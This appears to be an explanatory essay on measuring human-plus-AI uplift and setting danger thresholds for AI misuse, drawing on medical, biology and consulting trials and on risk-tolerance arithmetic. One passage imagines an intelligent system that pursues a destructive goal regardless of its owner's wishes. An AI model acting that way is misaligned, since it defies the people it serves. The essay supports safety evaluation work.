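# Can We Identify the Level of Human-plus-AI Performance at Which Serious Danger Begins?

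## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write programs, explain laboratory methods and answer examination questions at a professional level. A person working with one may manage tasks that neither could finish alone, and a few of those tasks are dangerous, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. AI companies and governments therefore try to identify levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Many tests measure the model by itself, but the danger in these examples depends on joint performance, which is the score or success rate that a person and a model reach when they work together on a task.

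The two measures can differ widely. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old models). A fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The fourth group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using LLMs.

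The transcripts show that information was lost both when users described the case and when they read the models' answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users told them too little. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the information. The models offered about two conditions per conversation, roughly a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between the two kinds of test the "preformulation gap", because someone has already picked out the relevant facts in a test question, whereas patients have to do this themselves. Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which provides most of what they need for a diagnosis. In a classic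 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66.

Other people benefit a great deal from the same kind of tool. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with an LLM put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one case, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The two studies differ in their models and tasks as well as their participants, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of medical training. Still, it is plausible that students who know which symptoms matter ask better questions and recognise good answers.

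### Effectiveness instead of intelligence

Discussions of AI risk often concern "highly capable" systems, but the meaning of the phrase is not obvious. One possible meaning is "intelligent". *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) takes what experts' informal definitions of intelligence have in common and turns it into a formal measure of, roughly, how well an agent acting by itself achieves goals across a wide range of environments. The measure doesn't cover whether anybody can get the agent to pursue the goals they have in mind.

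A rival proposal is to measure effectiveness, or how much an AI system adds to what a given person can do. System X is at least as effective as system Y if a person with X can do everything they could do with Y, in the same time or less. X is strictly more effective if the person also finishes at least one task faster with X. Let X(k) be the time the person needs to finish task k with system X, or infinity if they cannot finish it. Then X is at least as effective as Y when X(k) ≤ Y(k) for every task k.

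Because the definition requires a system to do at least as well on every task, it ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked. In an invented example, a person with system A takes one hour to translate a contract and six to repair a faulty program, while the same person with system B takes three hours for the contract and two for the program. Neither system is at least as effective as the other, because A is slower on the program and B is slower on the contract. With system C the two tasks take four hours and seven, so A and B are both more effective than C. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial ordering. The definition is also very strict, since a system that is better than another on ten thousand tasks but takes a minute longer on one does not count as "at least as effective".

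A partial ordering supports one inference about danger. If a person could do some specific harm with Y in a month, the same person could do it in a month or less with anything at least as effective as Y. But someone must first show that Y is dangerous, and the ordering doesn't help with that. It also doesn't provide a level, meaning a number that systems can approach and then exceed.

Setting a threshold requires adding either a single scale or a list of named tasks with a pass mark for each. A single scale, such as an average score over many tasks, ranks every system, but what the rank means depends on how the tasks are chosen and weighted. A system that helps greatly with one harmful task and little with anything else would rank near the bottom. A list assesses the harmful task separately, but it covers only the tasks that somebody thought to include. For questions about danger, the list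 seems clearly better because an average hides how much a system helps with a particular harmful task.

The ordering also depends on the user. A specialist may accomplish a lot with a system that is useless to a layperson, so the same two systems can rank in opposite orders for the two users. Any threshold on effectiveness therefore has to specify who is using the system and what else that person may use. The second condition matters because free tools improve every year, so an advantage that was remarkable last year may be ordinary today.

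Effectiveness differs from capability, meaning what the system can do alone, because it also depends on the user's control over the system. If a person could convey their goals perfectly and left all the work to the system, their success would depend only on the system's ability, and effectiveness would equal capability. Real users fall short of that, as the medical conversations show. When the person also carries out important steps, nobody has a clean way to separate the contribution of the system's ability from that of the user's control.

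### When an effective system is a dangerous one

Effectiveness can be treated as a warning sign if an AI system's help with some tasks carries over to others. Suppose tests show that a person with some system can organise large events, publish mathematical research and win unfamiliar games, none of which the person could do before. If this help carries over from task to task, it presumably extends to harmful tasks too, since they require much the same planning and troubleshooting. Whether anyone can establish this without testing the harmful tasks is a separate, hard problem. If the help does not carry over, we learn little from tests on safe tasks, but unexpected dangerous abilities should also be rarer. This last point is weaker than it looks, because a narrow system might help mainly with a harmful task that testers had no reason to try.

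An ineffective system is not necessarily safe. Imagine a highly intelligent system that always pursues one destructive goal, whatever its owner asks for. Its effectiveness is close to zero because the owner can do nothing new with it, but it is still extremely dangerous. Measuring effectiveness would also miss the danger of a less exotic system, one that follows instructions almost every time but occasionally fails catastrophically. Its users would find it very effective, but with enough use a catastrophe becomes likely.

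Thresholds on effectiveness therefore apply mainly to dangers that arise from what a person is trying to do. These are misuse and the speed-up of human work, which the definition covers because it counts time as well as success. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) includes a small randomised study of such a speed-up, in which five researchers tried to reproduce the computations behind 20 scientific papers, with and without an AI agent, and finished faster with one. The five were also coauthors of the study and had no answer key for checking the reproductions, so this is evidence about speed and not about correctness. Checking published computations faster harms no one, but faster AI research might do harm if it brings powerful systems sooner than anyone can prepare for them.

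When an AI system acts against its own users, the danger depends on the system's own abilities and conduct, including what it does without being asked. Effectiveness is mostly the wrong measure of that danger.

### The basic terms

*Uplift* is the change in a person's performance caused by access to an AI system. The medical students had a large uplift, while the members of the public had a negative uplift at naming conditions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label partly because it implies improvement, which the evidence does not always support. Another reason is that safety researchers use "uplift" for gains that might create or amplify a risk, while researchers on human performance use it for any measured gain, so the two groups can use the same word when asking different questions.

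Uplift is measured against a *control group*, the participants who do the same tasks without the AI system, and it depends on the *baseline*, the tools and knowledge those participants may use. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) let the control group search the internet but not use any LLM, and had them avoid even the AI summaries above Google's search results. Participants with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as this control group. If the control group had been allowed to use the previous year's chatbot, the ratio would presumably have been smaller, even though the newer models were the same.

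Those participants were *novices*, people with little or no training in the field under test. The cutoff varies by study. Zhang and colleagues used self-reported background to select people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments, ranging from students of English and philosophy to programmers. Some had practice in writing prompts for language models, so a novice in biology can be experienced with AI. This matters a good deal if skill with the tool accounts for much of the result. It probably does, because LLMs working alone often outperformed the novices who were using them. The medical study found the same pattern, though here the novices still gained from using the LLMs.

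A *threat model* describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, and what obstacles they face. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) gives the example of an unskilled person with few resources who acts alone and wants to cause a public disturbance. For that person, the relevant uplift might be the ability to complete a laboratory protocol with poor supplies and no new equipment. The same help would add very little to a government weapons programme, which already has equipment and specialists.

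That leaves two kinds of threshold, which are easy to confuse. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards when a model reaches it, such as "gives a novice substantial help in acquiring a biological weapon". Zhang and colleagues recount that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran trials with novices on roughly that question, and that the uplift it found contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard. A *risk threshold* is a stated amount of risk, in likelihood and severity, that someone judges to be too much. An invented example is a chance above one in 100,000 per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. People care about risk, but ability is what they can test, so in practice they use the capability threshold in place of the risk threshold. Getting from one to the other requires a threat model.

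### Whether a level exists, where it lies, and who could tell

The question of a danger level is really three questions, and people often run them together.

A level at which serious danger begins could exist in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, it is a point at which a small increase in joint performance brings a large increase in risk. There is no general reason to expect such a point, and Burden and Hernandez Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, observe that it is unclear how a system's level of intelligence affects its hazards at all. The weak sense requires only that risk rises with joint performance and at some point exceeds what people are willing to accept. That seems likely for many harms, although it is not guaranteed, because better tools also help those who defend against attacks. Even then, the level would be different for each threat model and each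 kind of user, and there is no reason for any of these levels to coincide with "human-level" AI. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably still evaluated positions less well than their opponents did, and won by searching much more deeply. Likewise, a person and a machine together can be dangerous while the machine remains bad at many things people do easily.

Locating the level is a separate problem. Suppose someone sets it at expert performance on difficult biology questions answered on a screen. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of their test sets, and novices with LLMs beat the experts on three, so by this standard ordinary people passed the danger level with the models of 2025. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) cautions that strong results on tests of knowledge may overstate how much the models help in a physical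 laboratory. Someone who sets the level at successful laboratory work would reach a different conclusion about the same models. More precise measurements would not settle this disagreement, because it is about which task should represent the danger.

Some researchers doubt that a single threshold is worth looking for. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which tried out a laboratory protocol on volunteers, concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies because the context varies too much. It recommends rich descriptions of how AI changes the way people work, and adds that regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs one unambiguous answer. Such descriptions are valuable because they can reveal why a person succeeded or got stuck. The claim about decisions is harder to accept, because a company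 with a finished model has to turn even a rich description into a yes-or-no decision about applying the stricter safeguards.

The last issue is whether anyone could check that the line is in the right place. A good enough test can show which side of the line a model falls on. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how their human participants would fare, so such a test needs real people. But even a good test cannot show that the line itself is correct. If a company sets its threshold too high, every model below it will pass, the reports will look the same as if the threshold were right, and the mistake may stay hidden until someone attempts the harm.

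## How the joint performance of a person and an AI is measured

A threshold on joint performance is useful only if testers can measure how well people do with a model and how well they would have done without it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that every study of dangerous abilities include at least three conditions. In the human-alone condition, people attempt a task with the tools they would normally have, such as search engines and documentation. In the AI-alone condition, the model attempts the same task without a person. In the human-AI condition, people attempt it with the model, through the interface that real users get.

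If the people working without the AI had no search engine, their scores would be artificially low, and the model's measured benefit would include help that the internet already provides. Without also testing the AI alone, testers couldn't tell whether a participant had guided the model to a solution or had just pasted in the question and copied the answer.

Let H be the average score of people alone, AI the score of the model alone, and HAI the average score of people with the model. The uplift ratio is U = HAI/H. Vaccaro and colleagues also define a synergy ratio, S = HAI/max(H, AI), which compares the joint score with that of the person or the model alone, whichever is higher. If people solve 10% of a set of laboratory puzzles alone, a model solves 80%, and people with the model solve 60%, then U is 6 and S is 0.75. The model makes these people six times as successful, but they would do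 better if they copied all its answers. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, S was below 0.37 for naming a relevant condition, and U was also below 1.

When S is low, joint performance could rise without any improvement in the model, simply because users learn to leave more of the work to it, so a low S should not be reassuring. In the invented example, users could go from 60% to 80% this way. For a task done entirely on a computer, the higher of the AI-alone and human-AI scores is therefore probably the better guide to what a determined person could achieve. On a physical task, however, a chatbot scores zero alone because it cannot do physical work. If the person also scores zero alone, the denominator of S is zero, so S is undefined for a pair that can do something neither partner could do alone.

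### Ratios, differences, odds and time

The uplift ratio is easy to understand. A value of 1 means the model made no difference, and 5 means people did five times as well with the model as without it. Anthropic has used the ratio in its own trials. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, and the ratios available for them range from 0.94 to 2.5. But the ratio has several defects.

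U becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has turned someone incapable of the harm into a viable threat, and they want it to trigger the highest level of scrutiny. This is partly reasonable, but U is infinite whether 1% of the assisted group succeeds or 90%. A score of zero in the unassisted group also doesn't prove that people are incapable without the model. If each of 20 unassisted participants has a 5% chance of success, there is a 36% chance that all of them fail, so the flag could be raised by chance.

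U also has a ceiling of 1/H when scores cannot exceed 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. If people already succeed 25% of the time without the model, U cannot exceed 4, so it would never reach that threshold, even if everyone succeeded with the model. This is a serious problem for trials with skilled participants, who start from a high score. A specialist who goes from 50% to 100% has a U of only 2.

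Finally, the same ratio can describe very different changes. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give U = 5. If 1,000 people make an attempt, the first rise means 40 more successes and the second means 600. The difference between the two scores separates these cases. The odds ratio does so as well. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds ratio is the odds with the model divided by the odds without it. These invented scores show how the measures diverge:

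| Success without AI | Success with AI | U | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | infinite | 10 points | infinite |
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points | 5.2 |
| 15% | 75% | 5 | 60 points | 17 |
| 90% | 99% | 1.1 | 9 points | 11 |

The last row shows the main advantage of the odds ratio. Going from 90% to 99% looks trivial as a ratio of successes, but failures have become ten times rarer, which could matter a lot for a plan with many steps. The odds ratio has no upper limit and gives an equally strong effect whether one counts successes or failures. However, people tend to misread it as a ratio of probabilities, taking an odds ratio of 17 to mean that success has become 17 times as likely when it has become 5 times as likely.

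The best measure depends on the threat. If many people might attempt a harm of moderate size, the difference in scores gives the most direct estimate of the number of extra successes. If a single success would be catastrophic, a rise from 1% to 5% may be intolerable, even though it is only four percentage points. It is safest to publish H and HAI themselves, so that readers can calculate the other measures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly recommends reporting the effect in its original units, a standardised version, and a confidence interval around it.

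Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that the ratio makes results comparable across studies that use different kinds of score, because it has no unit. This is doubtful for grades, because the ratio depends on the number at which the grading scale starts. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had GPT-4, the strongest model available at the time (June 2023). On product-development tasks, the average quality grade was 4.38 without the model and 5.68 with it, so U was 1.30. If the graders had started the same scale one point lower, the grades would have been 3.38 and 4.68, and U would have been 1.38 for the same work.

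The other half of the consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Those without the model took about 38 minutes on average, and 84% got the right answer. Those with it took about 31 minutes, and 71% got the right answer, but their answers received a higher average grade for coherence (6.90, compared with 5.86). For the same people, U is therefore 0.85 when measured by correctness and 1.18 when measured by coherence.

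The consultants' results show why time is a poor measure by itself, although the definition of effectiveness includes it and speed is what matters for some dangers. Time is also hard to average, because people who never finish have no completion time. Suppose two people in ten finish a task without AI, each in an hour. With AI, those two finish in half an hour and four others finish in three hours. The average time among finishers rises from one hour to more than two, even though nobody is worse off. Reporting the share of people who have finished after each hour avoids this problem.

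### What testers have to fix in advance

Testers first have to decide who will take part. The guidelines for randomised trials recommend measuring participants' knowledge of the field and skill with AI before assigning them to groups, because these are likely to have the largest influence on how much people gain. Even among similar participants, the same average can result from very different individual gains. If the average success rate rises from 10% to 19%, everyone may have gained nine points, or one person in ten may now succeed every time while the others have gained nothing. The second possibility is more worrying, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that safety depends more on the worst-case uplift for determined bad actors than on the average uplift for typical users.

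Training people to use the tool also affects their results, sometimes for the worse. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, some of the consultants received an overview of how to write good prompts along with GPT-4. The overview raised average quality slightly on the product-development tasks, from 5.68 to 5.86. On the problem that GPT-4 handled badly, 60% of the consultants with the overview got the right answer, compared with 71% of those who had only the model. This group was also the fastest, at about 26 minutes. Perhaps the overview made them trust the model more. A trial that gives one group a model and a training course, and the other group neither, cannot separate the effects of the two.

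Researchers must also choose how much time to give participants. An afternoon's trial can underestimate what someone could do with six months to practise and learn which of the model's answers to believe. A short trial can also overestimate the model's benefit, since some of the early gain may come from excitement about a new tool.

A trial with one model measures only how people perform with that model. It may understate what people can do outside the trial, where they can consult several models and compare the answers. Testers also have to record the exact version, because a company can update a model in the middle of a study without telling anyone. Vaccaro and colleagues list other things that could strengthen the model's help: software that lets it search, use tools or work through many steps, more computing time per answer, and further training on specialised material. They want researchers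 to state these in advance and, where possible, vary them.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. A model that refuses dangerous requests will show little uplift on dangerous tasks, but it might be very helpful to someone who found a way around the refusals. A trial with safeguards on measures the product. For a capability threshold, turning them off seems clearly right, because that comes closer to measuring the underlying ability, and it would be circular to let a model stay below the threshold because of safeguards it already has. Vaccaro and colleagues advise using the interface that real users get, which suits the separate decision of whether a finished product is safe to release.

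The control group's tools are the hardest item to keep fixed, because AI models are free and easy to access. Suppose that people succeed 10% of the time without a model and 50% with one, so the true U is 5. If 30% of the control group secretly use an equally good chatbot, the group's success rate rises to 22% and the measured U falls to 2.3. The *Principles and Guidelines* call this contamination and suggest detecting it with activity logs, browser extensions and screen recordings.

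The reverse problem arises when people who have the model barely use it. If half of them ignore it, a rise from 20% to 60% among those who do use it appears as a rise from 20% to 40% for the group. The guidelines treat the comparison of whole groups as the main result because it preserves the benefits of random assignment, and they treat the estimate for actual users as a check. That estimate deserves more weight for questions about danger, because an attacker with access to a helpful model will presumably use it.

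Participants' motivation can also distort a trial. They know whether they have an AI model, and those without one may get discouraged, which inflates the measured uplift, or try harder to prove they don't need it, which shrinks the uplift. Researchers can't hide the model from the people using it, but they can give both groups the same screen layout, with the AI features switched off for one, and keep graders from knowing whose work they are marking. The task also has to be the right difficulty. If nearly everyone succeeds without help, the model can't make much difference. With dangerous tasks, the more likely problem is that the task is so long that nobody in either group finishes, and the trial will show no uplift even if the model took people most of the way. Scoring intermediate steps helps with this.

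The guidelines set a stricter standard of evidence than Vaccaro and colleagues do. The guidelines call for new claims about the effects of AI to meet a p-value below 0.005, meaning that a result at least as large would occur less than once in 200 trials if the AI made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the usual 0.05, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. The stricter standard is reasonable for keeping false findings out of a young field, but it seems backwards for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because with the same number of participants, testers are more likely to miss a real effect.

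### A baseline that keeps improving

Even a well-run trial goes out of date when the control group's ordinary tools improve. In 2012, a person with AlexNet, an early neural network for recognising images, could sort collections of pictures far too large to sort by hand. Free tools now do this much better, so AlexNet no longer adds anything to what a person can do, although it works as well as it did then.

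One way is to define effectiveness relative to a given year. System X is at least as 2022-effective as system Y if a person with X can do, in the same time or less, everything the same person could do with Y and the other technology and knowledge available in 2022. By 2030, many systems may be extremely 2022-effective but hardly 2030-effective, because everyone will have something similar.

If the danger level is based on the latest tools, it can rise with the models it is supposed to limit, and fixing the year prevents this. Suppose a company compares each new model only with the one before, and each raises people's success rate on some harmful task by a factor of 1.3. No single step looks alarming, but after five steps a success rate that began at 10% has reached 37%, which is a U of 3.7 measured against the original tools.

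The current baseline is still useful for measuring how much danger a particular release would add. A company that withholds a new model cannot take away the models people already have, so its decision affects only the difference between the new model and the existing ones. The fixed-year baseline measures how much the danger has grown in total. A trial could include a control group for each baseline.

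A fixed base year is hard to recreate because testers can restrict tools more easily than knowledge. They can block every product released after 2022, but they can't make participants forget a technique they learned from a chatbot in 2024, or a scientific discovery made by an AI system that is now widely known. As time passes, the control group therefore becomes less like the people of the base year.

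### When a pair does better than either partner

Researchers have run the three-condition experiment many times on harmless tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 comparisons. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

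People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on average, but worse than the better of the two partners alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In the terms used above, the typical experiment had a U above 1 and an S below 1. The pair did worse than the better partner by 0.27 on tasks where people chose among fixed options, but better by 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. That gain could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

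Which partner was stronger at the start mattered even more. When the human was better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one study, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In the same study, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. U is higher for the hotel reviews (1.25, against 1.11 for the birds), but only in identifying birds was the pair more accurate than either partner alone. A person made the final decision in nearly all of the experiments, and the explanation proposed in the meta-analysis is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

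If this pattern carries over to harmful tasks, the AI-alone score should be interpreted differently for novices and experts. A novice working with a model that knows far more than they do will, like the hotel-review readers, tend to perform somewhere between their own level and the model's, so the model's score is a rough upper limit on their joint performance. An expert who is still better than the model may perform better with it than either would alone, so testing only the model would underestimate the danger from experts. As models improve, people will outperform them on fewer tasks.

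This inference is uncertain. The experiments' results varied widely, almost entirely because of real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The experiments also predate today's models, and the meta-analysis left out tasks that a person or an AI could not attempt alone, including some of the most worrying ones.

The participants also had little opportunity to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers gave participants such feedback. The average result relative to the better partner was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference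 was larger when the AI also explained its answers: +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may well do harm when people cannot find out whether to trust them.

None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them might explain the difference. Feedback is still a plausible explanation. Berger and colleagues note that people learn well from prompt, accurate feedback and poorly when it is late or noisy. Someone attacking a computer system often finds out within seconds whether an attempt worked, while someone growing cells may wait for days and then not know what went wrong. If feedback does explain the difference, practice should raise joint performance faster in hacking than in biology, and a single-session test would underestimate joint performance more in hacking.

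### The point at which help becomes harm

All of these experiments measure how well people perform with the AI they had. In Joint Activity Testing, which engineers at Ohio State University developed in 2020, testers also vary how well the AI performs from case to case and record how people's performance changes with it. The method is meant for hospitals, aircraft and similar settings, where the danger comes from error rather than misuse.

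In the largest such study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated how worried they were about the patients in ten real intensive care cases. Depending on the case, they had no AI, a predicted chance of an emergency, notes highlighting the relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes. The developers describe the results in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). When the predictions were most accurate, participants were 53% to 67% better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they were 96% to 120% worse. A loss of more than 100% means that they worried more about the stable patients than about those in danger.

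Participants working without the algorithm easily handled some of the cases it got wrong. When they saw its prediction, they mostly failed to catch these mistakes, even when the notes pointed to data that contradicted it. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar and that its influence overwhelmed whatever effect the notes had.

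One can use results like these to estimate when an AI's help becomes harmful overall. For simplicity, this estimate assumes that every prediction is either of the best kind or of the worst, and uses the midpoints of the two ranges, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%. The gains and losses then balance when about 36% of predictions are misleading. Above that rate, the nurses would on average do better without the AI.

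The average is a poor basis for a safety decision. If 20% of predictions were misleading, average performance would still improve by 26%, but the nurses' judgement of one patient in five would be roughly the reverse of what it should be. A missed emergency also does far more harm than a needless check on a stable patient. The acceptable error rate is therefore well below 36%, and how far below depends on how one weighs these harms. AI Frontiers recommends looking separately at the cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails, but acknowledges that this is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm by itself.

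Misuse differs from the hospital case in two ways. First, an unreliable model endangers a nurse's patients, but it may protect an attacker's intended victims by misleading the attacker. Second, the researchers in the hospital study could use past cases with known patient outcomes, so they could measure the harm itself. Nobody can run a trial of biological attacks and count the casualties, so linking a misuse score to harm requires a threat model.

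## How a danger level is derived from a model of harm

A trial can show that people succeed twice as often with an AI model as without one. Whether that is too much depends on how likely the harm was without AI, how many people will attempt it, and how much extra risk people will accept. To derive a danger level, someone has to choose a tolerable increase in risk, model the steps from a person's intent to the harm, and estimate the chance of success at each step without AI. They can then solve for the uplift from AI that would raise the risk by the chosen amount.

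AI companies published their first thresholds without explaining how they chose them, as Karnofsky (2024) points out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He doesn't blame the companies, because thorough research could have taken years while the models kept improving. He proposes tying each threshold to a plausible threat model with either a "substantial" likelihood of more than $10 billion in damage or a "nontrivial" likelihood of more than $100 billion. The dollar figures are a start, but a derivation also needs numbers for "substantial" and "nontrivial".

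### How much added risk to accept

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may single out an ability that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds also allow a company to measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, and to be equally strict about both. A company that sets a risk threshold before testing its model will also find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

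The main objection, which Koessler and colleagues accept, is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. Such loose estimates are also easy to manipulate, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low one. GovAI therefore advises that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, and that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions. A company might keep a capability threshold that is too lax according to its own risk model if the ability has large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. This approach is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it allows some of the motivated reasoning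 that a limit fixed in advance was supposed to prevent.

Other industries have numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Industries and countries agree much less about disasters. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

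Whoever sets a tolerance also has to specify which risks it covers. US launch regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main kinds of rocket accident, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. By the same logic, the tolerance for biological attacks by individuals should be smaller than the tolerance for all misuse of a model.

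AI companies have mostly left their risk tolerances implicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's framework 16% for setting a risk tolerance. Readers can infer what OpenAI considers unacceptable from the framework's description of outcomes that "could cause millions of deaths". But such a description gives only the severity, and a risk threshold also needs a probability.

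### Solving for the uplift

Let b be the yearly probability of some harm without the model, and d the largest increase in that probability that people will tolerate. Suppose the model multiplies every attacker's chance of success by U and changes nothing else. As long as the harm is rare, its yearly probability becomes roughly b × U, which is an increase of b × (U − 1). Setting this equal to d gives the largest acceptable uplift:

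U∗ = 1 + d/b

Suppose people will tolerate an increase of 0.1 percentage points a year. If the baseline probability is 0.1%, U∗ is 2, so a model may at most double the attackers' chance of success. If the baseline is 0.01%, U∗ is 11. A model with an uplift of 5 would be well above the limit of 2 but well below the limit of 11. No trial of the model could show which baseline is correct, because the baseline measures the danger without the model.

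Actual estimates of the baseline differ by much more than a factor of ten. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virology experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. With the same tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, U∗ is 1.3 for a baseline of 0.3%, 21 for 0.005% and 1.1 for 1%. These forecasts include laboratory accidents, so they are too high as a baseline for attacks, but the spread would be hardly any smaller for attacks alone. The limits of 2.8 and 5 that Anthropic has used in a biology trial are both well within this range of U∗ values.

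The tolerance matters just as much. If people accepted an increase of only one in a million, the most lenient of the figures above for accidents that kill 1,000, U∗ would be 1.001 with a baseline of 0.1%. No trial could detect such a small uplift, so any measurable help would be too much. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to explain why the tolerance should be much higher for AI than for chemical transport or nuclear power. AI's benefits might be a good enough reason, but then someone has to estimate those too.

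Part of the trouble comes from writing the limit as a ratio. The baseline b is the number of attempts per year (n) times the chance that each one succeeds (p). If the model raises that chance to q, the added risk is n × (q − p), so the limit on the difference q − p is d/n, which doesn't depend on p. If there is one attempt every 20 years (n = 0.05) and the tolerance d is 0.1 percentage points, the model may add at most two percentage points to the chance that an attempt succeeds. That same limit allows a doubling for attackers who would otherwise succeed 2% of the time and an elevenfold rise for those who would succeed 0.2% of the time.

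For a rare and catastrophic harm, it therefore seems better to state the limit as a difference in success rates, although the number of attempts is still a guess. Koessler and colleagues also want increases in risk expressed in absolute terms.

They also point out that it is unclear whose AI systems belong in the baseline. If b includes every model already on the market, each new release gets a fresh allowance, a problem that a fixed base year prevents. If companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each can use the others' recklessness to justify its own. A baseline without AI avoids both problems, but it is getting harder to observe. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that there will soon be little data on what people achieve without AI, because attackers increasingly use it in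 ways that outsiders cannot see.

### More attempts and different attackers

The formula assumes that AI changes only the chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls this "efficacy uplift" and distinguishes it from "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to attack larger and better defended victims. It uses the method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per success, first without AI and then with it. Experts give a range for each quantity, and a computer draws thousands of random combinations from these ranges to produce a distribution of yearly harm. A company or regulator can then compare this distribution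 with a risk threshold.

If a model multiplies the number of attempts by V, the condition for staying within the tolerance becomes U × V ≤ 1 + d/b. When the right-hand side is 2, a model that makes attempts 1.5 times as common can multiply the chance of success by at most 1.33. In that case, a model that doubles the number of attempts uses up the whole tolerance, even if it helps nobody succeed. Trials cannot measure V, because participants attempt the task when researchers ask them to.

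Restricting access to the model, by contrast, raises the limit. If only half of the attackers can use it, the added risk halves and the limit goes from 2 to 3. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, include an access factor for each way of releasing a model, from internal use to publishing it for anyone to download and modify. They acknowledge that the values are their own guesses.

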